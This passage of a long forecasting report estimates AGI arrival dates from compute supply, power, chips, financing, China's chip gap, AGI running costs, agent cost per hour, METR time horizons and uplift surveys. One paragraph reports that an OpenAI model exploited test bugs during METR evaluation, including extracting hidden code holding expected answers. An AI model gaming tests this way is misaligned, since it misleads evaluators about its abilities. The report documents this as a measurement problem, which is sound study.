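The data constraint has since become less pressing. Developers now train models heavily on problems with checkable answers and use a model's correct solutions to train the next one. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, updated in October 2026, concludes that this largely solves the data shortage. Owen (2025), in *What will AI look like in 2030?*, a later Epoch AI report, again judged that the limits on data, power and investment all looked surmountable until 2030.

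### How fast supply has grown

Epoch AI's overview pages *AI scaling* and *AI data centers* list measurements up to November 2026. Growth is still fast, but most rates are below the fourfold trend.

| Measure | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold |
| Largest data center, by computing power | 3.3-fold |
| Largest data center, by power capacity | 2.3-fold |
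| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4-fold |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3-fold |

Quarterly chip sales, measured in computing power, grew about sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT set off a rush to buy H100s. Epoch AI found some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they were not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. In January 2026 the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents, which needed over 10 GW of power, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

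AI laboratories can increase their compute faster than the world's supply grows by taking a larger share of it, but only for a while. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their compute grew 3.5-fold a year and the total grew 2.5-fold, a 25% share would reach 100% in about four years.

The largest single site is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, with 1,475,000 H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. The largest site in September 2024 had 100,000. An H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic. With its chips working at half their peak speed, Colossus 2 could complete a run of about 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days.

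A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP in the same time would take about 23 million H100-equivalents. If the size of the largest site keeps doubling every seven months, a single site will reach that number in early 2029. Known construction plans imply slower growth. The largest site on Epoch AI's list for the coming years is Meta's Hyperion, which is planned to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028. Growth from Colossus 2 to Hyperion would mean a doubling about every ten months, and at that pace a site would reach 23 million in early 2030. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate therefore still looks achievable, although developers may choose not to train such a model. 80,000 Hours notes that the first stage of training, on text, has grown more slowly recently because developers found better uses for their chips.

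### How much power a training run needs

The power a run needs follows from its size, its length and the efficiency of the hardware:

power = training compute / (run time × useful FLOP per joule)

A run of 10^29 FLOP over 100 days requires about 1.16 × 10^22 FLOP/s. An H100 cluster doing 16-bit arithmetic at half its peak speed achieves roughly 3 × 10^11 useful FLOP per joule. The run would need 39 GW at that efficiency, or about 8 GW at 1.5 × 10^12 useful FLOP per joule.

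Newer sites fall between those two figures. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, put the first Colossus at 200,000 chips and 300 MW in March 2025. If the chips run 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, that is about 6.7 × 10^11 FLOP per joule. Since then the record for computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year and the record for electrical capacity 2.3-fold, so efficiency at the largest sites has improved by about 43% a year. In 2024, Epoch AI had assumed that chip efficiency would improve by 28% a year. Twenty months of improvement at 43% a year brings the figure for Colossus to about 1.2 × 10^12 FLOP per joule.

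| Hardware | Useful FLOP per joule | Power for 10^29 FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| H100 cluster, 16-bit | 3 × 10^11 | 39 GW |
| Colossus, March 2025, 8-bit | 6.7 × 10^11 | 17 GW |
| Largest sites, late 2026, extrapolated | 1.2 × 10^12 | 10 GW |
| Largest sites, mid-2027, extrapolated | 1.5 × 10^12 | 8 GW |

Half of peak speed is a generous assumption. Llama's training ran at about 40%, which would raise every figure in the last column by a quarter. Training for 200 days instead of 100 would halve the figures, but a developer who trains for too long finishes with outdated methods, and Epoch AI doubted that runs would exceed a year.

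Ten gigawatts is enough for around ten million American homes. It is also a fifth of the roughly 50 GW projected for 93 large AI data centers that the International Energy Agency (IEA) tracks (Morales, 2026, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*). No single campus is likely to supply that much soon, but developers can spread a training run over several sites, as Google probably did with Gemini Ultra, and draw on more than one regional grid. The sites have to exchange updates constantly. Epoch AI calculated that links in line with existing trends would support runs of 3 × 10^29 to 2 × 10^31 FLOP, which would make the connections between sites a smaller obstacle than electricity.

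### Why a shortage of electricity matters more than its price

A gigawatt of power for a year, at $60 per megawatt-hour, costs

1,000 MW × 8,760 hours × $60 ≈ $526 million

The data center that uses the electricity costs far more. Pilz and colleagues' figures for Colossus imply a cost of $23 billion per gigawatt for the hardware alone. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives a capital cost of $6.4 billion for a Chinese site with 170 MW of computing equipment, or about $38 billion per gigawatt.

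The $38 billion comes to about $7.5 billion a year over five years, so electricity is about 7% of the combined cost. Tripling the price of electricity would raise the total by only 13%, but leaving the finished site idle for a year would waste $7.5 billion, enough to buy 14 years of electricity. A developer therefore has good reason to pay two or three times the normal price for power that is available now.

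The difficulty with electricity is connecting new power projects and data centers to the grid. Epoch AI (2025) found that developers can build a gigawatt-scale data center in two years or less, but its 2024 study allowed three to five years for a rapid expansion of power generation. More than 2,500 GW of projects, including wind farms, solar farms, batteries and data centers, are stuck in connection queues worldwide, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. The IEA estimates that better equipment and more flexible rules could allow up to 1,600 GW of these projects to connect in the near term. Gas turbines and transformers are also scarce, the trade magazine Modern Power Systems reports.

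Many developers plan to generate their own power. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counted 177 GW of planned gas capacity dedicated to data centers. The IEA expects only 15 to 27 GW to be running worldwide in 2030, according to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. The IEA's satellite tracking shows that many of these projects are still at an early stage, which helps explain the gap. AI data centers are also hard for a small power station to supply because their demand swings quickly and widely. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that agreements to buy power from small nuclear reactors grew from 25 GW at the end of 2024 to 45 GW, but these agreements are conditional.

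Building power stations also costs more than buying from the grid. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that by 2030 the infrastructure to power a training run would cost about 40% as much as the chips. That would be a large expense, but it would not stop a company already spending tens of billions. Local opposition could be harder to overcome. In a March 2026 Gallup poll cited by AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*, 71% of American adults opposed AI data centers in their area.

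The IEA's forecast that electricity demand from AI will triple by 2030 implies that growth in computing power will slow. If 2025 is the starting point, demand grows about 25% a year. With efficiency improving 43% a year, computing power would then grow about 1.8-fold a year, well below the recent 2.5-fold growth in chip sales. But the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that the capacity of AI data centers more than tripled in 18 months, so their expansion would have to slow considerably for the forecast to come true.

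### Chips and money

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes all of the world's leading AI chips. For years, production of AI chips could grow faster than chip production as a whole because they displaced other products, mainly phone chips. They now take up about half of TSMC's most advanced capacity, according to 80,000 Hours, so that share can double only once more. After that, supply can grow only as fast as TSMC builds factories, and those factories need lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

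80,000 Hours considers it possible that ASML, working flat out, could support growth of only 20% a year in chip production from 2029. If each chip also improved by 30% a year, total computing power would grow by

1.20 × 1.30 = 1.56

or a little over 50% a year, compared with three- to fivefold growth recently. The 20% is a judgment by industry analysts about a situation that has not arisen yet. TSMC invested only about $150 billion over the past five years, and it could spend much more if AI companies were earning trillions.

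In 2024 Epoch AI thought AI chip production was limited most by high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor running, and by the advanced packaging that joins the two. Production has kept growing. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of computing power in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second.

Money has not run out either, but companies are relying more on outside funding. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's computing bill at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. In June, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Beyond that point they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep building. Epoch AI nevertheless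 concluded in a case study of Anthropic that financing is unlikely to be the first thing to hold back computing.

Growth in AI computing gets harder to finance towards 2030. Pilz and colleagues found that the cost and power needs of leading AI supercomputers doubled every year from 2019 to 2025. If that continues, the leading system will go from $7 billion and 300 MW in March 2025 to $224 billion and 9.6 GW in March 2030. Morales reports $4 trillion in spending on data centers by then. 80,000 Hours thinks investment on this scale could pay for itself, since the leading AI companies' revenue is about $100 billion a year and has more than tripled annually. Four more years at that rate would bring it to roughly $10 trillion, almost a tenth of the world economy. AI would have to do a large part of the world's office work to earn that much, so forecasting that the money will be available already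 means assuming something close to AGI.

### China's shortage of chips

In China, electricity is abundant and chips are scarce. Huawei, the country's largest AI chip developer, has one of China's biggest AI data centers at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the center's size from satellite images. They counted the cooling units on each building to work out how much heat, and therefore how much computing equipment, it could handle. Then they used Huawei's chip sales to judge which chips were inside.

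Three buildings at Horinger were running, with about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model. Their combined computing power equals that of about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That was 7% of Colossus 2's capacity at the time, and is between 5% and 6% using Epoch AI's late-November update of its Colossus 2 figures. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data center regions and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, when Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million.

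Horinger also uses more electricity for the same work, about 2,100 watts per H100-equivalent before cooling, compared with 1,500 for Colossus in 2025. A run of 10^29 FLOP in 100 days on such hardware would need about 25 GW. China might be able to supply that much electricity, but the run would also need about 140 facilities like Horinger.

Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, attribute the gap to American export controls, which restrict what Huawei most needs to expand. Its worst shortage is of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese production increases. But over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the two 2028 ratios gives 99, so Huawei would produce about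 1% as much computing power as Nvidia that year.

TechNode (2026) reports that the AI company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips at another site in Inner Mongolia. If the chips perform as Epoch AI assumes for the next building at Horinger, they would provide as much computing power as about 78,000 H100s. DeepSeek intends to use them to run models and has no current plans to train on them. China is therefore unlikely to make up the difference if shortages slow construction in the United States before 2030.

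### How a slowdown changes the dates

Suppose that progress towards AGI depends on effective compute, and that a forecaster doesn't know how much more AGI needs. Let x(t) be the number of orders of magnitude gained by year t, g(t) the number gained during that year, and p(x) the probability the forecaster gives to each order of magnitude. Then

P(AGI arrives in year t) ≈ p(x(t)) × g(t)

If growth halves, so does the chance of AGI in each year. The lost probability doesn't disappear but moves to later years.

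For example, suppose a forecaster at the end of 2026 thinks AGI needs between zero and eight more orders of magnitude of effective compute, with every value equally likely. Before the slowdown, training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, which together add 1.08 orders of magnitude a year. After it, each grows only 1.5-fold a year, which adds 0.35. The eight-order range is hypothetical, but the slower rate is close to what 80,000 Hours expects if growth in both computing and research staff falls sharply, in which case two years' progress would take five to seven years.

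| Probability of AGI | No slowdown | Slowdown from 2032 | Slowdown from 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2028 | 2028 | 2028 |
| 50% | 2030 | 2030 | 2032 |
| 75% | 2032 | 2033 | 2037 |
| 90% | 2033 | 2037 | 2041 |

A slowdown from 2030 has no effect on the early dates but a large effect on the late ones. It reduces the chance of AGI from 13.5 percentage points a year to 4.4. If 2030 begins without AGI, the forecaster's new median would be 2036 with the slowdown, or 2032 if fast growth were going to continue.

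80,000 Hours' own estimates have a similar shape. Assuming no major pause, it puts the chance of transformative AI at about 40% within the next few years, before progress starts to slow, and 30% between then and 2036. The remaining 30% covers everything else. That is roughly 13 percentage points a year up to the end of 2029 and 5 a year afterwards. The author warns that these numbers can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

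Others expect the slowdown at about the same time. 80,000 Hours reports that the AI Futures Project's model also has compute growth slowing gradually. A forum comment headed *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* predicts training systems of 2 GW in 2028 and 5 GW between 2029 and 2031, each costing at least $50 billion a year. The commenter expects training compute to grow little faster than chips get cheaper once a company has about 10 GW, half for training and half for running models.

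Better software could partly make up for slower growth in computing power. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing did about 1.8 times as much work as a year earlier. If training algorithms also kept improving threefold a year after 2030, the forecaster's 75% date would be 2034 instead of 2037. But researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also need chips. Continued improvement in algorithms while computing growth slows, perhaps because AI does more of the research, would affect the later dates about as much as two extra years of fast growth in chips.

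## What it would cost to run AGI in place of people

Most employers have no reason to use an AGI that costs more per hour than the people it would replace. But a laboratory might pay $10,000 an hour for a system that designs better AI, so an expensive AGI could transform research years before it affected ordinary jobs.

Some forecasters include a price limit in their definition of AGI, as the AI Impacts surveys and LEAP do, though their limits differ. Others predict when the ability will exist and assume it will soon become affordable. Fewer estimate the running cost separately, and the best-known attempt to do so gave AGI very low odds.

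### Ten steps to transformative AGI

In 2023 Open Philanthropy held an essay contest about AGI, which it defined as AI that can do nearly all economically valuable work at roughly human cost or less. The judges' estimates of the chance of such AI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) put the chance at 0.4% in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*.

"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" interprets the definition of AGI strictly. The AI has to be at work across the economy by 2043 and cost no more than $25 an hour, including its share of the training cost and a robot body where the job needs one. About 90% of the world's workers earn less than that. A system that outperformed every human expert but cost $1,000 an hour would not count.

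| Step | Probability, given the steps above it |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies invent cheap, capable robots and build them in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
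| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |

Multiplying the ten probabilities gives

0.60 × 0.40 × 0.16 × 0.60 × 0.46 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.004

A running cost below $25 is the least likely condition, but that alone does not explain the low total probability. If it were certain, the total would be only 2.5%. If fast learning were also certain, the total would be about 6%, still below the judges' range.

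The step about learning reflects how people acquire skills. A cook tastes one soufflé to improve the next, and an AI cook can't bake a hundred in sequence any faster than a person can. If AGI had to learn skilled jobs over 20 or 30 years, as people do, algorithms invented in 2035 would come too late. Developers would need a shortcut, such as realistic simulations or many copies that pool their experience.

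### Working out the hourly cost

The cost of running an AGI for an hour is

(FLOP/s the AGI needs / FLOP/s per chip) × rental price of a chip per hour

Suppose that a chip delivers 10^15 useful FLOP/s and rents for $2 an hour. Estimates of the brain's processing rate then give these costs:

| FLOP/s needed | Where the figure comes from | Chips | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Carlsmith, low end of his synapse count | 0.01 | $0.02 |
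| 10^15 | Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 1 | $2 |
| 10^17 | Carlsmith, high end of his synapse count | 100 | $200 |
| 10^20 | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, low estimate | 100,000 | $200,000 |
| 10^21 | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, high estimate | 1,000,000 | $2 million |

Doubling the price of chips doubles every figure in the last column, but moving from Carlsmith's middle figure to the 10^20 estimate multiplies the cost by 100,000. Uncertainty about how much computation the brain performs therefore matters far more than uncertainty about chip prices. LEAP's cap of five times the cost of human labor also makes little difference on this scale.

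Allyn-Feuer and Sanders got such high figures by making two corrections to earlier estimates. Researchers had needed a network of about 1,000 artificial units to imitate one nerve cell, which multiplies the estimate by about 1,000. Nerve cells also compute during the process that determines whether they fire, which multiplies it by about another 100. At $2.50 an hour for an H100, the AGI would cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour.

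They thought better hardware could close only a small part of this gap. At the high estimate, each AGI would use about $100,000 of electricity an hour, and a hundred million of them would use roughly as much power as the Earth receives from the sun. They concluded that if cheap AGI exists by 2043, it will almost certainly be because AGI needs far less computation than the brain.

They allowed for that possibility by assigning a 10% chance to each of ten orders of magnitude for the computation required, from 10^16 FLOP/s or less to 10^25 or more. They also estimated how much more computation a dollar would buy than in 2023. The 16% is the chance that the requirement and the price of computation together bring the cost down by at least five orders of magnitude, from $250,000 an hour to $2.50 or less.

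| FLOP/s needed | Improvement needed in computation per dollar | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 or less | 10-fold | 10% × 98% = 9.8% |
| 10^17 | 100-fold | 10% × 48% = 4.8% |
| 10^18 | 1,000-fold | 10% × 8% = 0.8% |
| 10^19 | 10,000-fold | 10% × 2% = 0.2% |

These add up to 15.6%. A running cost of $2.50 an hour leaves the rest of the $25 for training and robots. On the same assumptions, the probability of a drop of four orders of magnitude, to $25 an hour for running the system alone, is about 26%. A forecaster who follows Carlsmith and assumes a requirement of 10^15 FLOP/s would put the probability above 50%, because that much computing already cost only $2.50 an hour in 2023. Using 50% would raise the final estimate only to about 1.2%.

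### Is it fair to multiply ten probabilities?

Multiplying the probabilities is correct as long as each one takes full account of the steps before it. If two steps each have a 50% chance and are independent, the chance of both is 25%, but if one breakthrough would deliver both, it is 50%. People easily overlook such links, and small errors build up over many steps. With ten steps, raising each probability from 80% to 90% raises the result from 11% to 35%.

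Critics of the essay made this objection and added that progress in one area can make up for failure in another. AI that was good only at research might invent better robots, faster ways to learn and more efficient chips, so one success would make several later steps more likely. They also doubted the estimate of the brain's computation, because AI already matches people at many visual tasks with a tiny fraction of the computation that the estimate implies for the brain's visual areas.

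Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated the complaint about multiplication and acknowledged that a framework with ten steps is "almost fated to produce low odds". They replied that they had worded the steps broadly enough to cover many routes and had made the probabilities conditional. For example, they assumed that a world close to AGI would build chip factories and power stations much faster than the world does today. But they also thought AGI would make war, regulation and engineered pandemics more likely, so conditioning lowered some of their probabilities.

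Their reply is right in principle, but the 46% for chips and power looks too low. In almost two-thirds of the cases where running costs fall far enough, AGI needs 10^16 FLOP/s or less, which is ten H100s at most. A hundred million such workers would therefore need the equivalent of up to a billion H100s. The world had the equivalent of more than 15 million in January 2026. If that stock grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach a billion in under five years. If a shortage of lithography machines slowed growth to about 56% a year, it would still take less than ten. Power is a more serious obstacle because a billion H100s would draw about 1,500 GW, though chips are becoming more efficient every year.

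### How prices have changed since 2023

The essay's assumptions about chip prices have held up well. In May 2023 the cheapest cloud price for an H100 was $4.76 an hour. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed $2.50 for a very large buyer and thought the price could not fall below about $1. Pilz and colleagues' figures for Colossus in 2025 imply about $35,000 of hardware per chip, which is $0.80 an hour over five years, or about $0.90 with electricity. Epoch AI's figures for Huawei's less efficient site at Horinger in 2026 imply roughly $1.90 for the same computing power. Neither hourly figure includes staff or profit, so $2 is a reasonable round figure for the rental price.

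Software has improved far more than hardware. The essay expected computation per dollar to grow about 27% a year. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates, very roughly, that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. For example, in April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. In December GPT-5.2 did as well with 5 million. Each of its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, equivalent to about fivefold in a year.

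Several improvements contribute to this decline. Developers train small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones, teach models to reason more briefly, and find ways to produce each token with less calculation. If the first AGI costs more than a person, the wait until it reaches the same price is

log(AGI's hourly cost / hourly wage) / log(yearly factor by which the cost falls)

For a wage of $25, the wait in years would be:

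| First AGI's cost per hour | Hardware improves 27% a year | Cost falls 5-fold a year | Cost falls 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250 | 10 | 1.4 | 1 |
| $2,500 | 19 | 2.9 | 2 |
| $250,000 | 39 | 5.7 | 4 |

If the cost of running AI keeps falling at recent rates, even an extremely expensive AGI would become affordable within about six years. But Epoch AI gives reasons to expect a slower decline. Models below some minimum size may never make good general agents, and small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use.

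### What an agent costs per hour of human work

The price of any given ability is falling, but the newest models use more computation on each task. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that in about seven years models had grown 4,000-fold and the number of tokens they generate per task had grown about 100,000-fold. He asked whether AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in many steps, were becoming more expensive relative to people who could do the same work.

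Ord used a METR chart showing that the length of software tasks an agent can complete with a 50% success rate grows with the money spent on each attempt. Dividing the spending by the task length gives the agent's cost per hour of human work, however long the agent itself takes. A human engineer cost $120 an hour.

Agents cost between $0.40 an hour (xAI's Grok 4) and $40 an hour (OpenAI's o3) at their most economical task lengths. They cost much more near the limit of their abilities, where Grok 4 reached $13 an hour and o3 reached $350 an hour on tasks of an hour and a half. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. Agents capable of longer tasks also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord concluded that METR's trend might show what agents can do long before it is economical to use them for it.

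Ord's method probably overstates the costs. METR's chart applies one spending limit to every task. Raising GPT-5's limit above $10 mainly lets it finish a few tasks that take people more than four hours, and those successes raise its overall score. Ord's calculation then assumes that tasks of typical length cost as much as the higher limit, when they usually cost far less. GPT-5's successful attempts at tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29. For the leading models in METR's data, successful attempts near the limit of their abilities cost about 3% of what it would cost to pay a person, and that share did not increase as the models improved.

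The 3% may be too low as a general estimate, because among tasks of the same length, agents tend to succeed at the cheaper ones. But Ord's evidence for rising costs depends heavily on o3 and GPT-5, and he acknowledged that METR had estimated their prices from those of an older, unusually expensive model. Epoch AI adds that he looked only at models that were state of the art at release, which leaves out how quickly the same abilities get cheaper afterward.

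An employer also has to pay for failed attempts and for somebody to check the work:

cost per success = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) / success rate

A two-hour task costs $240 at the engineer's rate. At 3% of that, an agent's attempt costs $7.20. If an engineer needs half an hour to check each attempt and half of them succeed, each success costs ($7.20 + $60) / 0.5, or about $134. That is still less than $240, but checking accounts for nearly 90% of it. If checking took an hour, each success would cost about $254, slightly more than having the engineer do the task. Agents therefore have the greatest cost advantage on tasks where a computer can do most of the checking, such as programming with automatic tests.

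### Where people are still cheaper

On longer, open-ended work, an agent's advantage may disappear as spending rises. METR (2026) proposed measuring the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and an agent would make equal progress. It tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Interviews with two frequent contributors suggested that shortening the training time by 1% takes about 16 hours of human work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour.

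METR gave each agent a version of the program that trained the model in about 86 seconds. After more than $10,000 of spending, the estimated horizons ranged from zero to $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real improvement and mistook random variation for progress. The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 beat people at budgets of up to a few thousand dollars but then stopped finding improvements, so any further money would have achieved more if spent on human work.

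Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its setup wasted many of those experiments. But it doubts that a more efficient setup would find bigger improvements. The estimate of human cost is uncertain, and the test did not cover people and agents working together, which might do better than either alone. Developers have released stronger models since July.

People and agents work together at OpenAI, where agents complete a little under half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The median researcher there was using just over $600 of AI a day in mid-August, according to Fortune (2026), and $2,400 a day at list prices by November, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Daily use therefore doubled twice in about three months, slightly slower than the pace Emberson describes in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling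 roughly every month*. The heaviest users reach $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

At $2,400 a day, 250 working days come to $600,000 a year. The daily figure is twice the cost of eight hours of work at METR's rate of $150 an hour, although OpenAI's researchers may earn much more than that. OpenAI's actual cost is probably lower, because it runs its own models and doesn't pay itself a profit.

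This spending measures how much AI each researcher uses, and one researcher can run many agents at once, so it does not show that agents cost more than the people whose tasks they do. At 3% of an engineer's $120 an hour, $2,400 would buy about 670 hours of engineering work a day, the output of more than 80 people. Researchers are unlikely to be getting that much useful work, so many of the agents' tasks must either cost more than METR's or be worth much less than an engineer's time. Monthly doubling cannot continue for long, since six more months would bring the median to about $154,000 a day.

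There is no price to compare for work that agents cannot yet do. Patel would presumably pay well for an AI video editor that learned his preferences over months, but nobody can sell him one. Such an agent may be expensive when it first appears, and how long it stays expensive will depend on whether prices keep falling as fast as they have for mathematics and programming.

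## Extrapolating measured progress, and models in which AI speeds up AI research

Forecasters can also extend a measured trend in what AI can do. The simplest such forecasts assume that progress continues at its recent pace. More elaborate models include a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research and so produces still better AI.

### Time horizons and capability scores

The best-known measure is METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled people to complete software tasks and records how long they take, as *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains. An AI model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. For a task that takes a person time t, the fitted chance of success has the form

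P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the time horizon, the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time, and b measures how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and b is 0.8, the AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about two hours, but reaches 99% only on tasks of about two minutes. An AI with a long horizon can therefore be unreliable on much shorter tasks.

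Horizons have grown exponentially, and the growth has sped up. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR later revised its test, adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons* reported that horizons on the new version, Time Horizon 1.1, were growing about tenfold a year, which means doubling about every 110 days. The same article predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending and developers could no longer expand it faster than their total compute.

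The latest estimates are much less certain than the trend. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explained that METR had few very long tasks, had often guessed how long those would take a person, and was running out of tasks that the best models could not do.

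Cheating makes progress harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated attempts that involved cheating. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

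Even a precise horizon would not give a date for AGI, because nobody knows how long a horizon AGI needs. The following dates extend the trend from 12 hours in early 2026, with a working year of 2,000 hours:

| Horizon needed | Doubling every 110 days | Doubling every 210 days |
|---|---|---|
| One working month | 2027 | 2028 |
| One working year | 2028 | 2030 |
| Ten working years | 2029 | 2032 |

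METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software problems with clear criteria for success. An AI could have a horizon of a year on these and still fail at a week of work that involves colleagues, changing goals or matters of taste. Extrapolation also has a mathematical problem, because a system that could do every task a person can do, whatever its length, would have an infinite horizon, and steady exponential growth never reaches infinity. Some forecasters therefore expect each doubling to take less time than the one before, but they disagree widely about how much less.

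The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks, so it doesn't depend on a single test. Epoch AI estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and an ability for each model, which lets it compare models tested on different benchmarks. The leading score was about 161 in August 2026 and was rising by about 15 points a year. But the points have no natural meaning, and no score corresponds to AGI. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

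### Extrapolating uplift and revenue

The AI Futures Project originally used time horizons to predict when its Automated Coder would arrive, meaning an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. By August 2026 it preferred uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up people's work. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, argued that forecasters can more easily estimate what uplift corresponds to an Automated Coder than what time horizon does.

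An AI that gives no help has an uplift of 1, so AI's contribution is the uplift minus 1. The simple version of the method assumes that this contribution doubles at regular intervals:

months to AC = doubling time × log2[(uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

Daniel Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2 for programmers at AI companies, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. AI's contribution then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log2(19), or about 4.2 doublings. That is 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. Other plausible inputs give different dates:

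| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time in months | Uplift needed | Arrival of AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 20 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 | 32 | September 2028 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | September 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 | 20 | May 2029 |

The AI Futures Project's full model implies an uplift of 32 in its median case. The other inputs come from conflicting evidence about how much AI helps. A METR study measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. An internal Anthropic survey in April 2026 gave an average of 4. Surveys there seven months earlier had given 1.25, which would mean that AI's contribution was doubling every two months. Lifland and colleagues adjusted this to about 3.5 months because Anthropic's newest model at the time was unusually far above the trend. Kokotajlo used 5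 months because he also gave weight to other researchers who expected slower growth.

Self-reports deserve caution. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents said AI made them a median of three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value, possibly because they knew of earlier studies in which people had overestimated how much AI helped them. Respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. On those figures, the value AI added was doubling about every seven months, which would move Kokotajlo's date to January 2029. They expected their work to be 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027, which implies even slower growth.

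METR (2026) had also criticized Anthropic's use of an earlier staff survey, citing its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that AI made Anthropic's employees four times as productive, but wrote in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that such a gain would radically shorten his timelines.

Code output offers another way to estimate how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, but cautions that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) calculated that, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models imply that researchers' total output more than doubled, though others at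 METR disagreed.

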